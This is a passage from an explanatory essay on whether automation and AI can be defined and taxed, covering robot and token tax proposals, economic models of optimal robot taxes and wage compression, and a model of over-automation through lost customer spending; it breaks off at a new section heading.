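# Can automation be defined and taxed without distorting which AI gets built?

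## Automation, taxes and what counts as a distortion

An automation tax is a tax on machines or software that do work people used to do, or on the firms that install them. Much of the literature calls it a robot tax, although most recent proposals concern software. The fiscal motive is that the government loses revenue when income moves from workers to the owners of machines, at a time when displaced workers need help. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, as Korinek and Lockwood note in *The future of tax policy* (2026). Automation can't be measured directly, so a tax has to fall on something countable, such as a robot, a unit of computing or a dismissed employee. Firms then adjust whatever is counted, and some of those adjustments affect what kind of AI developers decide to build.

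### How the debate developed

In February 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot at a level similar to the worker it replaces. He told the news site Quartz that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work owes income tax and social security tax on it (Delaney, *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*, 2017). Gates wanted the money to pay for care of the elderly and smaller school classes, and accepted that the tax would slow the spread of robots. The same month the European Parliament rejected a tax on robot owners that would have funded support and retraining for displaced workers. Prodhan reported in *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots* (2017) that the robotics industry welcomed the vote, while Mady Delvaux, the member who had written the underlying report, said her colleagues had disregarded citizens' concerns. Parliament did ask the European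 Commission for common definitions of autonomous systems and smart robots, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

In August 2026 Gates again proposed taxing robots, and added a tax on AI tokens (the units of text or other data that a model reads and writes). He argued in an essay, covered in Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens* (2026), that an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot at once. Others had already proposed taxes on AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described proposals in Congress ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on the energy data centers use. One bill would tax tokens to fund jobs in construction and care if AI causes mass unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator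 Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of the leading AI companies, according to a New York Times column excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. In October, Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) sorted the options by who would pay: data center operators, chip importers, AI companies, employers and others.

### The task view of production

Economists mostly study automation with a task model, in which production consists of many tasks and the firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine for each one. The firm uses the machine when *r/b* is less than *w/a*, where *r* is the machine's hourly cost, *b* is how much it gets done in an hour, *w* is the worker's hourly wage and *a* is how much the worker gets done in an hour. As machines get cheaper or better, firms automate tasks one at a time, and a job disappears only when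 most of its tasks have been automated.

Automation directly hurts workers when machines take over tasks that employers paid them to do. But it also makes production cheaper, which lets firms sell more and hire for the tasks that still need people, and new tasks appear that people do better than machines. These gains may not outweigh the losses. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recounts a warning by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that innovation skewed toward replacing more and more workers can hold down both wages and productivity growth.

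Suppose a phone company buys access to one language model. On the help desk, the model answers billing questions that agents used to answer, and the company keeps fewer agents. In the accounts department, an accountant has the same model draft reconciliations, checks them, and gets through more of the books in a day. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) uses customer service and accounting software to illustrate the two effects, automation and assistance. The company's bill for tokens would not distinguish between them. Assistance could also reduce employment, since a company with a fixed amount of bookkeeping may need fewer accountants once each of them works faster. The review makes the similar point that tools that make workers more productive can reduce employment where firms cannot expand output to match.

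Automation is even harder to distinguish from assistance within a single job. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm hands AI several consecutive steps and has a worker validate the result at the end. That is automation if we classify individual steps, but it may well be assistance if we classify whole jobs. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tries to classify tasks across countries. Its coding rules cover separately whether technology could replace labor in a task, whether it could assist, and which is likelier to prevail in a given country around 2026. They also allow "both" and "unclear" as answers, which are workable for research, but a tax office needs a definite classification to issue a bill.

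Some economists would like policy to favor human-complementary AI, which raises the value of the work people still do instead of replacing it. In *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson similarly define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. After reading their paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he still did not know what "pro-worker" meant and was not sure anyone did.

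### What a tax changes, and who pays

A tax on machines raises *r* in the comparison above, so tasks that a machine did only slightly more cheaply go back to people, while tasks with a wide cost gap stay with the machine. A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates. If the government takes a fifth of whatever profit the firm makes, the plan that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. Falk and Tsoukalas derive this result in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) and complain that the policy debate often confuses the two taxes.

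The firm that pays a tax may not bear its burden. The final division of that burden, called the tax's incidence, depends on who can most easily switch to an alternative. Tyler Cowen compared a robot tax with a wage subsidy on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2017. Employers can capture part of a subsidy by lowering wages. A robot tax may do more for workers if firms readily give up robots when the price rises, but those firms might turn to natural resources or a factory abroad rather than to workers at home. Cowen thought almost any result was possible, depending on how strongly demand for robots and demand for labor respond to price. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, is more certain, arguing in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) that owners pass capital taxes on to workers by investing less, which slows growth in productivity and then in wages. Michel also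 disputes that the tax code favors machines over people, and the size of any such gap remains contested.

How a government should judge the tax depends on the tax's purpose. A tax meant to raise revenue ideally falls on a base that hardly shrinks when taxed. For redistribution, incidence matters most, because a tax meant for the owners of AI does little good if their employees bear it. A corrective tax, also called Pigouvian after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes a firm pay for the harm it causes to others, and it succeeds only if behavior changes. Gates wanted his robot tax both to slow adoption and to raise money, but these aims conflict because the tax raises nothing from robots it deters firms from adopting. Faivre and Cen, in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), add funding AI oversight as a purpose, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) adds acquiring a public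 stake in AI companies. Lawmakers have mostly skipped the question of purpose. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that the discussion moved to "which tax?" before anyone had settled what the tax was for.

### The argument for leaving machines untaxed

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to settle and can rely mostly on AI or mostly on people, whom it pays $30 an hour.

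| Method | Hours of work | AI service | Total cost, no tax | Total cost, 60% tax on the AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI | 100 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $9,400 |
| Mostly people | 250 | $1,000 | $8,500 | $9,100 |

Without the tax, the insurer uses AI and spends $7,000. With it, the insurer switches to people and spends $9,100. That is $2,100 more, but the government collects only $600. The other $1,500 pays for a more expensive way of settling the same claims. If the government had charged $600 on the insurance policies themselves, the insurer would have kept using AI and spent $7,600 in total. A tax below 50% would not have made this insurer switch, though it might well have moved a competitor whose two methods were closer in cost. Michel points out that when the taxed input goes into something other firms buy as an input, the added cost builds up from one stage of production to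 the next.

Diamond and Mirrlees gave this reasoning its general form in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). Production is efficient when no change in the use of inputs would yield more of one good without less of another. Economists already knew that a perfectly run economy would be efficient in this sense. The paper showed, surprisingly, that efficiency remains desirable even when the government cannot reach the ideal distribution of income and has to rely on taxes that distort what people buy. One version of the proof starts by assuming that the government has chosen the best taxes it can but the economy still wastes inputs. The government could then pay every household slightly more. People would buy a little more, firms could use the wasted inputs to produce the extra goods, and everyone would be better off, so the original taxes cannot have been the best ones. It follows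 that the government should tax what consumers buy but not what firms sell to each other, which includes most AI that would automate work.

The proof needs several assumptions. Firms compete and take prices as given. Either they earn no pure profit, because doubling their inputs exactly doubles their output, or the government takes all of it. The government can tax every good that consumers buy or sell, at any rate it likes, and producers do no direct harm to consumers. Diamond and Mirrlees said they did not expect the result to hold if the government lacked some of those taxes or if firms kept pure profits. The assumption about profits is hard to take for granted in AI, where Korinek and Lockwood list monopoly profits from market concentration among the gains worth taxing.

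Jacobs, in *Optimal Inefficient Production* (2015), finds that the theorem generally does not hold when individuals produce with different technologies. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes optimal once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

Whether the insurer's switch to people is wasteful also depends on what else those workers could be doing. The switch used 150 extra hours of work and saved $3,000 of AI, or $20 for each extra hour. That is a waste if each hour would have produced $30 of value elsewhere. But if the workers' time is worth less than $20 an hour elsewhere, because they would be unemployed or doing something they are bad at, the method with more people is cheaper for society, even though the insurer's accounts show the opposite. A corrective tax on automation rests on this kind of claim, that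 the firm's costs differ from society's. Gates, who knows the efficiency objection, made a looser version of the claim in 2026. He wrote that critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a richer world can "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed."

The theorem also assumes that firms choose among existing technologies and do not invent new ones, so it does not show whether a tax would lead developers to build a different kind of AI.

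### What there is to tax

Most proposals pick one of six tax bases, the base being the thing on which the tax falls. None of them coincides with automation.

| Base | What the tax falls on | What it catches by mistake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Owning or running a robot | Robots that assist their operators | Software |
| Investment | Buying equipment, often through smaller deductions or credits | Equipment that replaces nobody | AI that firms rent by the month |
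| Service | Sales of automated services, such as robotic delivery | Services no person ever provided | Automation inside the seller's own business |
| Token | Text and data that a model reads and writes | The accountant's assistant | Robots and software that use no tokens |
| Compute | Chips or processing power | Scientific computing, ordinary cloud storage | Automation that needs little computing |
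| Lost job | Layoffs that follow automation | Layoffs with another cause | Vacancies that firms never fill |

Even the countable bases are harder to define than they sound. An expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* asked, "What counts as one robot?" and had the same doubt about tokens, since software can split and rearrange data without limit. Electricity is easier because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen ask whether the power behind a search engine counts as AI use when the searches also generate training data. There seems to be a trade-off, because the bases that inspectors can measure best, such as power and chips, have the loosest connection to jobs, and job loss, which the tax is about, is the hardest to prove. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that tokens are the best compromise because they track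 use, leave a record that auditors can check, and put innovation at less risk than the alternatives.

A distortion is a change in what people make, buy or invent that comes from the tax and not from underlying costs and benefits. By that definition, a corrective tax set at the right level distorts nothing, but the same tax set too high or on the wrong base does. A tax on AI can change the amount of AI that firms build and use, which is what most economists have in mind when they object to robot taxes. It can also change which kinds of AI get built, because the direction of invention responds to incentives, as *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* notes. A higher tax on AI for help desks than on AI for accountants would give developers a reason to build for accountants. A flat tax on tokens would give them no such reason unless the two uses needed different numbers of tokens.

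Economists have written far less about control. AI is controllable to the extent that its operators can see what it is doing, correct it and stop it, and these things cost money. A model that writes out its reasoning for people to check uses more tokens than one that only gives an answer, and adding a second model to monitor the first uses more computing power. A tax on tokens or computing power would therefore make oversight more expensive, whatever its effect on employment.

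## Models that tax robots to narrow wage gaps

The theorem that machines should go untaxed assumes that a government can tax each kind of labor at its own rate. Real governments can't, because they observe a person's income but not their ability or hours worked. A surgeon working short hours and a machine operator working long ones pay the same tax if they earn the same income. Several economists have studied whether a robot tax could help with redistribution under that limit. Most find that it could, at a rate below 10%, but that society as a whole would gain very little.

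### How a robot tax can support an income tax

Suppose an engineer earns $50 an hour and a machine operator earns $20, or $800 before tax for a 40-hour week. The government would like to tax engineers heavily and top up the operator's pay. But an engineer can earn $800 in 16 hours, and if the support for people earning $800 is generous enough, some engineers will cut their week to two days and collect it. The government can't tell them apart from operators, so it has to either give operators less or tax engineers less than it would like. Economists call this limit an incentive constraint, and they analyze it using an approach that dates back to a 1971 paper by James Mirrlees.

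Now suppose the government taxes robots that do operators' work. Firms buy fewer robots and compete for operators, whose wage rises to $21. Engineers are less productive with fewer robots, so their wage falls to $48. Economists call this narrowing of the pay gap wage compression. An operator now earns $840 in a full week, and an engineer would need 17.5 hours to match that instead of 16. An engineer who poses as an operator therefore has less free time than before, so the government can be slightly more generous to operators before engineers start cutting their hours.

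The tax also makes production less efficient, but the first robots firms give up are the ones that barely paid for themselves. A very small tax therefore wastes almost nothing, yet it starts to narrow the wage gap immediately. As the rate rises, the waste grows faster than the reduction in the wage gap, so the best robot tax in these models is usually above zero but small.

The argument works only if the tax can change relative wages. If an engineer were worth two and a half operators in any job, no tax on machines could change the ratio of their wages, and the tax would be pure waste. The argument also differs from that of Bill Gates, who in 2017 wanted to tax robots to replace the tax revenue from lost jobs. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) notes that automation raises total output and total tax revenue in its model, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

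### A tax that ends when today's routine workers retire

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro revised their model substantially before a journal published it in 2022. In the revised version people do either routine or non-routine work. Routine work consists of many tasks, and for each one a firm uses either a routine worker or a robot. Output is

*Y = A · (X + R)¹⁻ˢ · Nˢ*

where *X* is the number of robots, *R* is hours of routine work, *N* is hours of non-routine work, *A* is general productivity and *s* is the share of the value of output that goes to non-routine workers. Robots and routine hours appear as a simple sum because a firm can swap one for the other. Non-routine work multiplies that sum, so each non-routine worker becomes more valuable as robots get cheaper and firms install more of them.

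In the model, robots can do the same work as routine workers, so as long as firms use both, the routine wage equals the price of a robot including tax. A fall in robot prices therefore lowers routine wages, and a 5% tax on robots raises them by 5%. With *s* at 0.48, the value that fits US data, and with hours of work unchanged, the model's formulas imply that a 5% tax would lower the ratio of non-routine to routine wages by about 10%. The loss would be about 0.25% of the part of output that non-routine workers account for. A 10% tax would lower the ratio by 18%, but the loss would be 0.9%, more than three times as large.

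People in the model work for four decades and are retired for two. They choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it. Non-routine skills are easier for some people to acquire than for others. Rebelo and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that it reproduces US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017, starting with 56% of workers in routine jobs and non-routine workers earning 19% more than routine workers. They then computed the best combination of an income tax and a robot tax for a government that cares equally about everyone. They repeated this with faster technical progress and with an earlier start.

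| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2018 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Starts in 2018, and robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0 |

These rates replace the taxes firms already pay on robots, which Rebelo and colleagues put at 1.8% of the purchase price after the 2017 US tax reform and 3.8% before it. The main plan would therefore raise the tax on robots by about three percentage points in its first decade and cut it below its 2018 level by the third.

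The rate falls because the government has two ways to help people whose work robots can do: transferring money to them and encouraging them to train for other work. Only transfers help a 50-year-old assembly worker who can no longer retrain, and a robot tax makes those transfers cheaper to provide. But generous transfers to routine workers would give people who haven't yet chosen an occupation less reason to train. The best plan therefore gives future routine workers little support, and 88% of new workers choose non-routine skills, compared with 71% under the existing tax system. With support that low, no non-routine worker is tempted to pose as a routine one, so the incentive constraint no longer binds and a robot tax to loosen it would only waste output.

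If robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did, non-routine workers earn about five times as much as routine workers by the third decade, yet the best robot tax is zero. Nearly all new workers have trained for non-routine work by then, so almost the only people still earning the low wage are older workers near retirement.

This result depends heavily on young people being able to train for non-routine work. When Rebelo and colleagues fixed the number of people in each occupation in advance, the best tax was higher and approached zero only in the very long run. They contrast their findings with an earlier model by Slavík and Yazici, where the best tax on equipment starts high and rises. That model has neither technical progress nor a choice of skills. Non-routine work offered reasonable protection from industrial robots, but it is less clear that it protects workers from language models,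 which can do a good deal of it.

Rebelo and colleagues accept that their plan works only if the government can commit to it. A government that had started the plan in 1988 should have stopped taxing robots in 2018, but one that starts in 2018 should tax them at 5.1%. The two face somewhat different workforces, since the 1988 plan would have led more people to train. But any government that reconsiders the plan will find some older workers who can't retrain and will want to help them with a new robot tax. Young people who expect this have less reason to acquire non-routine skills. It is hard to see how a legislature could bind itself for thirty years.

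Adding a robot tax to an already optimal income tax would be worth 0.21% of consumption on average, or about $105 a year to someone who spends $50,000. This average gain comes with a large transfer between workers. Some routine workers already in the labor force when the plan begins gain as much as 2.2% of their consumption, and non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much.

### Why the right policy might be a subsidy

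In a model with only two occupations, a tax that raises routine wages always narrows the gap between rich and poor. But in the United States, routine workers such as clerks and machine operators tend to be in the middle of the wage distribution. Thuemmel (2018) therefore used three groups in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*. Cognitive non-routine workers, such as managers, earn the most, and manual non-routine workers, such as cleaners, earn the least. A robot tax that raises routine workers' wages narrows their gap with managers but widens their gap with cleaners.

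In theory, the government's best policy could then be either a tax on robots or a subsidy. A tax is easier to justify if robots mostly widen the wage gap at the top, and if narrowing that gap would greatly reduce how much income taxes discourage work. A subsidy makes sense if the gap at the bottom matters more on both counts. Thuemmel fitted the model to US wage data and to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how industrial robots affected local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. In the fitted model, if workers can't change occupation, the best robot tax is 1.8% and is worth $21.14 per person per year.

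If workers can switch occupations, the best tax falls to 0.86% and the gain to $9.22 per person per year. When the tax raises routine wages, some non-routine workers move into routine jobs, and the added competition lowers those wages somewhat. Thuemmel also modeled falling robot prices. As prices fall, the gain with fixed occupations rises for a while but never exceeds $25, and it eventually becomes negligible whether or not workers can switch. Thuemmel concluded that the case for taxing robots was not strong.

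The published version of the paper, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), includes other kinds of capital and is even less favorable to a robot tax. Its best policy is to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them only as they get cheaper. Most of the benefit of reforming the current system comes from changing the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. That last result matters for defining automation in law, because a definition is needed only if the government wants to treat robots differently from other equipment.

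Thuemmel's gains are far smaller than the 0.21% of consumption in the model by Rebelo and colleagues, probably partly because the two models count different things as robots. Thuemmel relied on evidence about industrial robots, while Rebelo and colleagues count every input that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, which would include much office software. The broader category affects wages more, so taxing it can achieve more, but a tax office would find it much harder to identify. The rest of the tax system also matters. According to Thuemmel, an early version of the paper by Rebelo and colleagues had robot taxes of up to 10% alongside a flexible income tax, and up to 30% alongside a simpler one with a flat payment to everyone.

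### A formula based on wage data

Both of these models need detailed assumptions about who does which task. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) avoids most of them. In its thought experiment, the government raises the robot tax slightly, which changes wages at every level, and then adjusts the income tax so that people at each point in the wage distribution are exactly as well off as before. Whether the change is an improvement therefore doesn't depend on how much the government cares about the poor, only on whether the government ends up with more money. If it does, the robot tax was too low.

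Extra money can come from people working more. When wages are closer together, high earners have less reason to hold back their effort, and the government collects income tax on what they add. The best robot tax is the one at which this extra income tax just offsets the revenue lost on robots that firms no longer buy. In simplified notation,

*t = ∫ m(z) · [E(z) / K] · h(z) · g(z) dz*

where *t* is the robot tax and *z* is a position in the wage distribution, from the lowest paid at 0 to the highest paid at 1. The integral adds up the following over all positions:

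- *m(z)* is the share of an extra dollar of earnings that goes in income tax.
- *E(z)/K* is earnings at that position divided by total spending on robots.
- *h(z)* measures how strongly hours of work respond to wages. It is the response when other income is adjusted to keep the worker equally well off, divided by one plus the response without that adjustment.
- *g(z)* is the percentage by which the proportional wage gap between neighboring positions widens when the number of robots rises by 1%.

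Suppose, with invented numbers, that every position has an income tax rate of 30%, earnings 400 times total spending on robots, and an *h* of 0.25. Suppose also that 10% more robots would widen the gaps between neighboring wages by 0.01%, which makes *g* equal to 0.001. The best robot tax is then 0.3 × 400 × 0.25 × 0.001, or 3%. Without an income tax, the formula would give a robot tax of zero, because there would be no extra revenue to collect. It would also give zero if robots lowered everyone's wage by the same percentage, because in this framework the tax is a response to unequal effects on pay.

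Costinot and Werning took the wage effects from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots in the United States. In their April 2022 draft, the best tax on robots was between 3.78% and 6.42%. In the published paper, it is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reported for MIT in *Should we tax robots?* The same method gives much lower tariffs on imports, between 0.02% and 0.12% in the draft and between 0.03% and 0.11% in the published paper. Costinot and Werning explain that Chinese imports affected wages about as much as robots did, but robots make up a much smaller share of the economy. Each dollar spent on robots therefore has a larger effect on wages, which leads to a higher tax.

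Costinot and Werning show in a simple economy that the best tax on robots can fall as robots get cheaper and spread, even if inequality grows and the government cares about the poor. The best tax depends on how much one more robot changes relative wages, not on how much all the robots so far have changed them. Costinot told Dizikes that in an economy with many robots already, the next one "matters less and less for inequality." Rebelo and colleagues give two further reasons. Each percentage point of tax reduces output more when robots are cheap and firms rely on them heavily. Routine workers should also work fewer hours by then, so there is less to gain from raising their hourly wage.

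Thuemmel objects that the formula is valid only if the economy already has the best possible taxes. Costinot and Werning reply, in effect, that it can still show which way to change the robot tax. If the actual tax is below the formula's figure, raising it slightly and making the right change to income tax would leave the government with money to share out. They concede that where the income tax is far from ideal, the best policy could be a large robot tax or a large subsidy. But the gain would be minimal even then, and a government would do better to fix the income tax directly.

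### When AI replaces cognitive workers

Industrial robots mostly replaced people in the middle of the wage distribution or below it. If AI replaces better-paid cognitive workers, it can narrow wage gaps instead of widening them. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* presents a model with cognitive and manual workers and two kinds of capital: AI and traditional capital, such as machinery and buildings. In the model, adding traditional capital raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages, while adding AI lowers them.

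While the government is redistributing from cognitive workers to manual ones, AI narrows the wage gap that makes redistribution hard, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax traditional capital. The best policy reverses once AI has pushed cognitive wages so low that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. The government then wants to help cognitive workers, but manual workers might cut their hours to qualify for the same help. More AI now widens the wage gap, so the government should tax AI and subsidize both traditional capital and manual work. A universal basic income would not change these conclusions.

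The paper derives only whether each kind of capital should be taxed or subsidized, not at what rate. It suggests that the turning point could come soon, given how fast AI is improving. Cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs at that point, but nobody in the model can switch between the two types. In Thuemmel's model, letting people switch halved the optimal robot tax and cut the gain from it by more than half. Something similar might happen here, since cognitive workers who moved into manual jobs would lower manual wages and close part of the gap without a tax.

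The model treats AI as a single kind of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, separates software from the hardware it runs on. Physical capital includes computing power and robots as well as ordinary machines. Every machine needs instructions from either a person or AI software, and neither the machines nor the instructions can produce much alone. The goal in this paper is to reduce inequality in total income, including income from owning AI, and the government pays out the tax revenue equally to everyone.

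In the short run, a tax on AI software, such as a tax on tokens, reduces inequality, and it may reduce it more than a tax on hardware because fewer people own AI software. But the effect fades because software becomes abundant much faster than the inputs it works with, and most of the income goes to the scarce inputs. If some essential tasks still need people, nearly all the income eventually goes to workers and the owners of physical capital. If AI can do every essential task, it goes to the owners of computing power and robots. In both cases the share that goes to AI software shrinks toward zero, so a tax on it eventually collects almost nothing. Taxes on computing power and robots keep working because hardware owners still earn income.

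Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how households and companies would react, so their ranking of taxes doesn't account for lost efficiency, and they recommend no rates. They also leave for future research how the economy affects the direction in which AI develops. The robot models omit this effect too, because robots in them get cheaper at a pace that no tax can change.

### When the tax office taxes the wrong machines

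All the models in which a tax narrows wage gaps assume that the government knows which capital widens them. Rebelo and colleagues assume that it observes every purchase of a robot, and they define a robot by its effect on workers. A tax inspector would see only an invoice, which, like the phone company's bill for tokens, doesn't show that effect. If the tax falls on equipment that makes routine workers more productive, it lowers their wages and widens the gap it was meant to narrow.

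These invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose firms spend $100 billion a year on machines that replace routine workers and $500 billion on equipment that assists them. The government taxes the replacing machines at 5%, but mistakenly taxes a tenth of the assisting equipment, or $50 billion, at the same rate. Firms buy 5% less of whatever is taxed. Each dollar less spent on replacing machines raises routine workers' total pay by 20 cents, and each dollar less spent on assisting equipment lowers it by the same amount. By a standard approximation, the waste is half the tax rate times the fall in purchases.

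| Result | No mistakes | A tenth of assisting equipment taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in purchases of replacing machines | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Fall in purchases of assisting equipment | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| Rise in routine workers' pay | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Wasted output | $125 million | $188 million |
| Tax revenue | $4.75 billion | $7.13 billion |

The tax office classifies 90% of the assisting equipment correctly, but taxing the other 10% by mistake cancels half of the benefit to routine workers, because firms spend five times as much on assisting equipment as on replacing machines. Waste and revenue both rise by half, so a finance ministry that looked only at revenue would think the tax was doing better than planned. If the government taxed a fifth of the assisting equipment by mistake, routine workers would gain nothing. If firms spent equal amounts on both kinds of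 equipment, taxing a tenth of the assisting equipment would cancel only a tenth of the benefit.

Mistakes also lower the best tax rate. In this example, they halve the good the tax does at any given rate and make the waste one and a half times as large. If the best rate was 5% without mistakes, it falls to about 1.7% with them, and the net gain to society falls to a sixth of what it was. Thuemmel's gain of $9.22 per person per year would shrink in the same proportion to about $1.50, before the cost of any inspectors.

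Firms would make the problem worse by buying products that fall outside the tax's definition of a robot. A warehouse may buy untaxed software that eliminates the same jobs a robot would, in which case the tax raises costs without raising wages. It may also buy the same robot from a supplier that describes it as a tool for workers.

Costinot and Werning's approach is better suited to an imperfect definition than the other models. Their formula needs only the effect on wages of whatever the government taxes. If the taxed category includes some equipment that assists low-paid workers, the category as a whole widens wage gaps less, so the formula gives a lower rate. But someone has to measure the effect for that category. The published tax rates of 1% to 3.7% are based on estimates for industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, so a government can't simply apply them to office software, tokens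 or computing power.

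## Models in which firms automate too much

A robot tax that works through wage compression gives up some output to make incomes more equal. In two other models, a firm that automates ignores the harm it does to others, so a corrective tax would make the economy more efficient. Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that lay off workers who are also other firms' customers. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) models displaced workers who can't borrow while they look for new work.

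### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector of identical firms whose workers buy the sector's products. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves part of the wage. The worker then earns and spends less, but the firm's rivals bear part of the resulting loss in sales. The table lists the model's symbols, with invented values for a two-firm example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
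|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 2 |
| *L* | Tasks in each firm | 100 |
| *w* | Pay for a task when a person does it | $100 |
| *c* | Cost of AI for the same task | $40 |
| *s* | Saving from automating a task, *w − c* | $60 |
| *λ* | Share of their income that workers spend in the sector | 80% |
| *η* | Share of lost pay that displaced workers recover | 50% |
| *ℓ* | Sales the sector loses per automated task, *λ(1 − η)w* | $40 |
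| *k* | How fast the cost of integrating AI rises | $100 |
| *α* | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | The firm's choice |

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to integrate. In the example, the 20th task costs $20 to integrate and the 40th costs $40. A firm saves $60 on each task but loses $20 of its own sales, so it keeps automating until integration costs $40, at the 40th task. If the two firms decided together, they would count the full $40 of sales they lose between them on each task, and would stop at 20 tasks each.

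Suppose each firm would earn $2,000 if neither automated. If each automates 20 tasks, both earn $2,200. But if one automates 40 while the other stays at 20, the first earns $2,400 and the second earns $1,800. Both therefore automate 40 tasks and end up back at $2,000. An agreement to stop at 20 would not hold, because 40 is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. Workers are also worse off than if both firms had stopped at 20, because the people each firm displaces lose $2,000 of income instead of $1,000.

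In general, the profit of firm *i* is

*πᵢ = Π₀ + L · [s·αᵢ − ½k·αᵢ² − (ℓ/N)·(α₁ + … + α_N)]*

where *Π₀* is what the firm would earn if nobody automated. The terms in brackets are the saving, the cost of integration and the firm's share of the sector's lost sales. Automating slightly more changes profit in proportion to *s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ*. The firm stops when this reaches zero, at

*α = (s − ℓ/N) / k*

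Firms acting together would count *ℓ* instead of *ℓ/N* and choose *(s − ℓ)/k*. A charge of *τ* on each automated task reduces the saving from *s* to *s − τ*, and it brings the firms to the joint choice when

*τ = ℓ · (1 − 1/N)*

The tax needed equals the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms, which is $20 with two firms, $36 with ten and nearly $40 with a very large number. A monopolist would need no tax, because it would bear the whole loss itself. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect over-automation to be worst in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies.

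### Taxing profits and taxing tasks

A tax on profits at rate *t* leaves the firm with *(1 − t)·πᵢ*. Automating slightly more now changes what the firm keeps in proportion to

*(1 − t) · (s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ)*

For any tax rate below 100%, this is zero at the same *αᵢ* as before. The factor *(1 − t)* multiplies the whole profit, so it cancels when the firm compares one level of automation with another. The next table shows one firm's profit in the example when its rival automates 40 tasks.

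| Tasks automated | Profit, no tax | After a 25% tax on profit | After a charge of $20 per automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $900 | $1,200 |
| 20 | $1,800 | $1,350 | $1,400 |
| 40 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| 60 | $1,800 | $1,350 | $600 |

The best choice is still 40 tasks under the tax on profit, but it is 20 under the charge per task.

The proof assumes that the firm can deduct every cost in full at the time of payment. If the firm could not deduct the cost of integration, a 25% tax would reduce the $40 gain on each further task to $30 without reducing that cost, and the firm would automate 30 tasks. A real corporate tax can therefore slow automation or speed it up, depending on its deductions.

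The charge also takes $400 from each firm, leaving it with $1,800, less than the $2,000 it earns without the tax. Firms gain only if the government returns the money to them as a fixed sum that doesn't depend on how much they automate. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that displaced workers would then get none of the revenue, and think it would be more natural to spend it on wage insurance and retraining. So whether the tax benefits both workers and owners depends on how the government uses the revenue, and businesses would have reason to oppose the version that helps workers most.

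### Which tasks count as automated

The tax works in this model only because it falls on the decision to automate one more task. Falk and Tsoukalas say that a government could set the rate from sector-wide figures alone, but would need to know how much each firm automates to collect the tax. They think purchasing and payroll records, mandatory reporting and audits could approximate this well enough. They also argue that an imprecise tax would still help, because the loss grows with the square of the excess automation. In the example, a charge of $10, half the correct amount, reduces each firm's automation to 30 tasks and achieves three quarters of the possible gain in profits.

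Taxing the wrong tasks does more damage than setting the wrong rate, much as taxing the wrong machines does in the models of wage gaps. Suppose each firm also uses AI to assist workers on other tasks, that this assistance doesn't affect anyone's pay, and that a charge would discourage it as much as automation. If the tax office can't distinguish the two and charges $20 for both, each firm gains $200 from less automation but loses $200 from less assistance, so there is no net gain. The best charge is $10, which achieves half of what a tax on automation alone would.

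Even a perfect list of automated tasks would not be enough to set the tax, because the harm comes from lost pay. If a displaced bookkeeper immediately finds an equally well-paid job, they spend as much as before, and the correct tax on automating their old job is zero. A start-up that uses AI from its first day lays off nobody, but in the model its tasks count as automated because it pays no wages for them. To tax it, an official would have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have hired, which is a problem for any legal test of automation.

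### Workers who can't borrow

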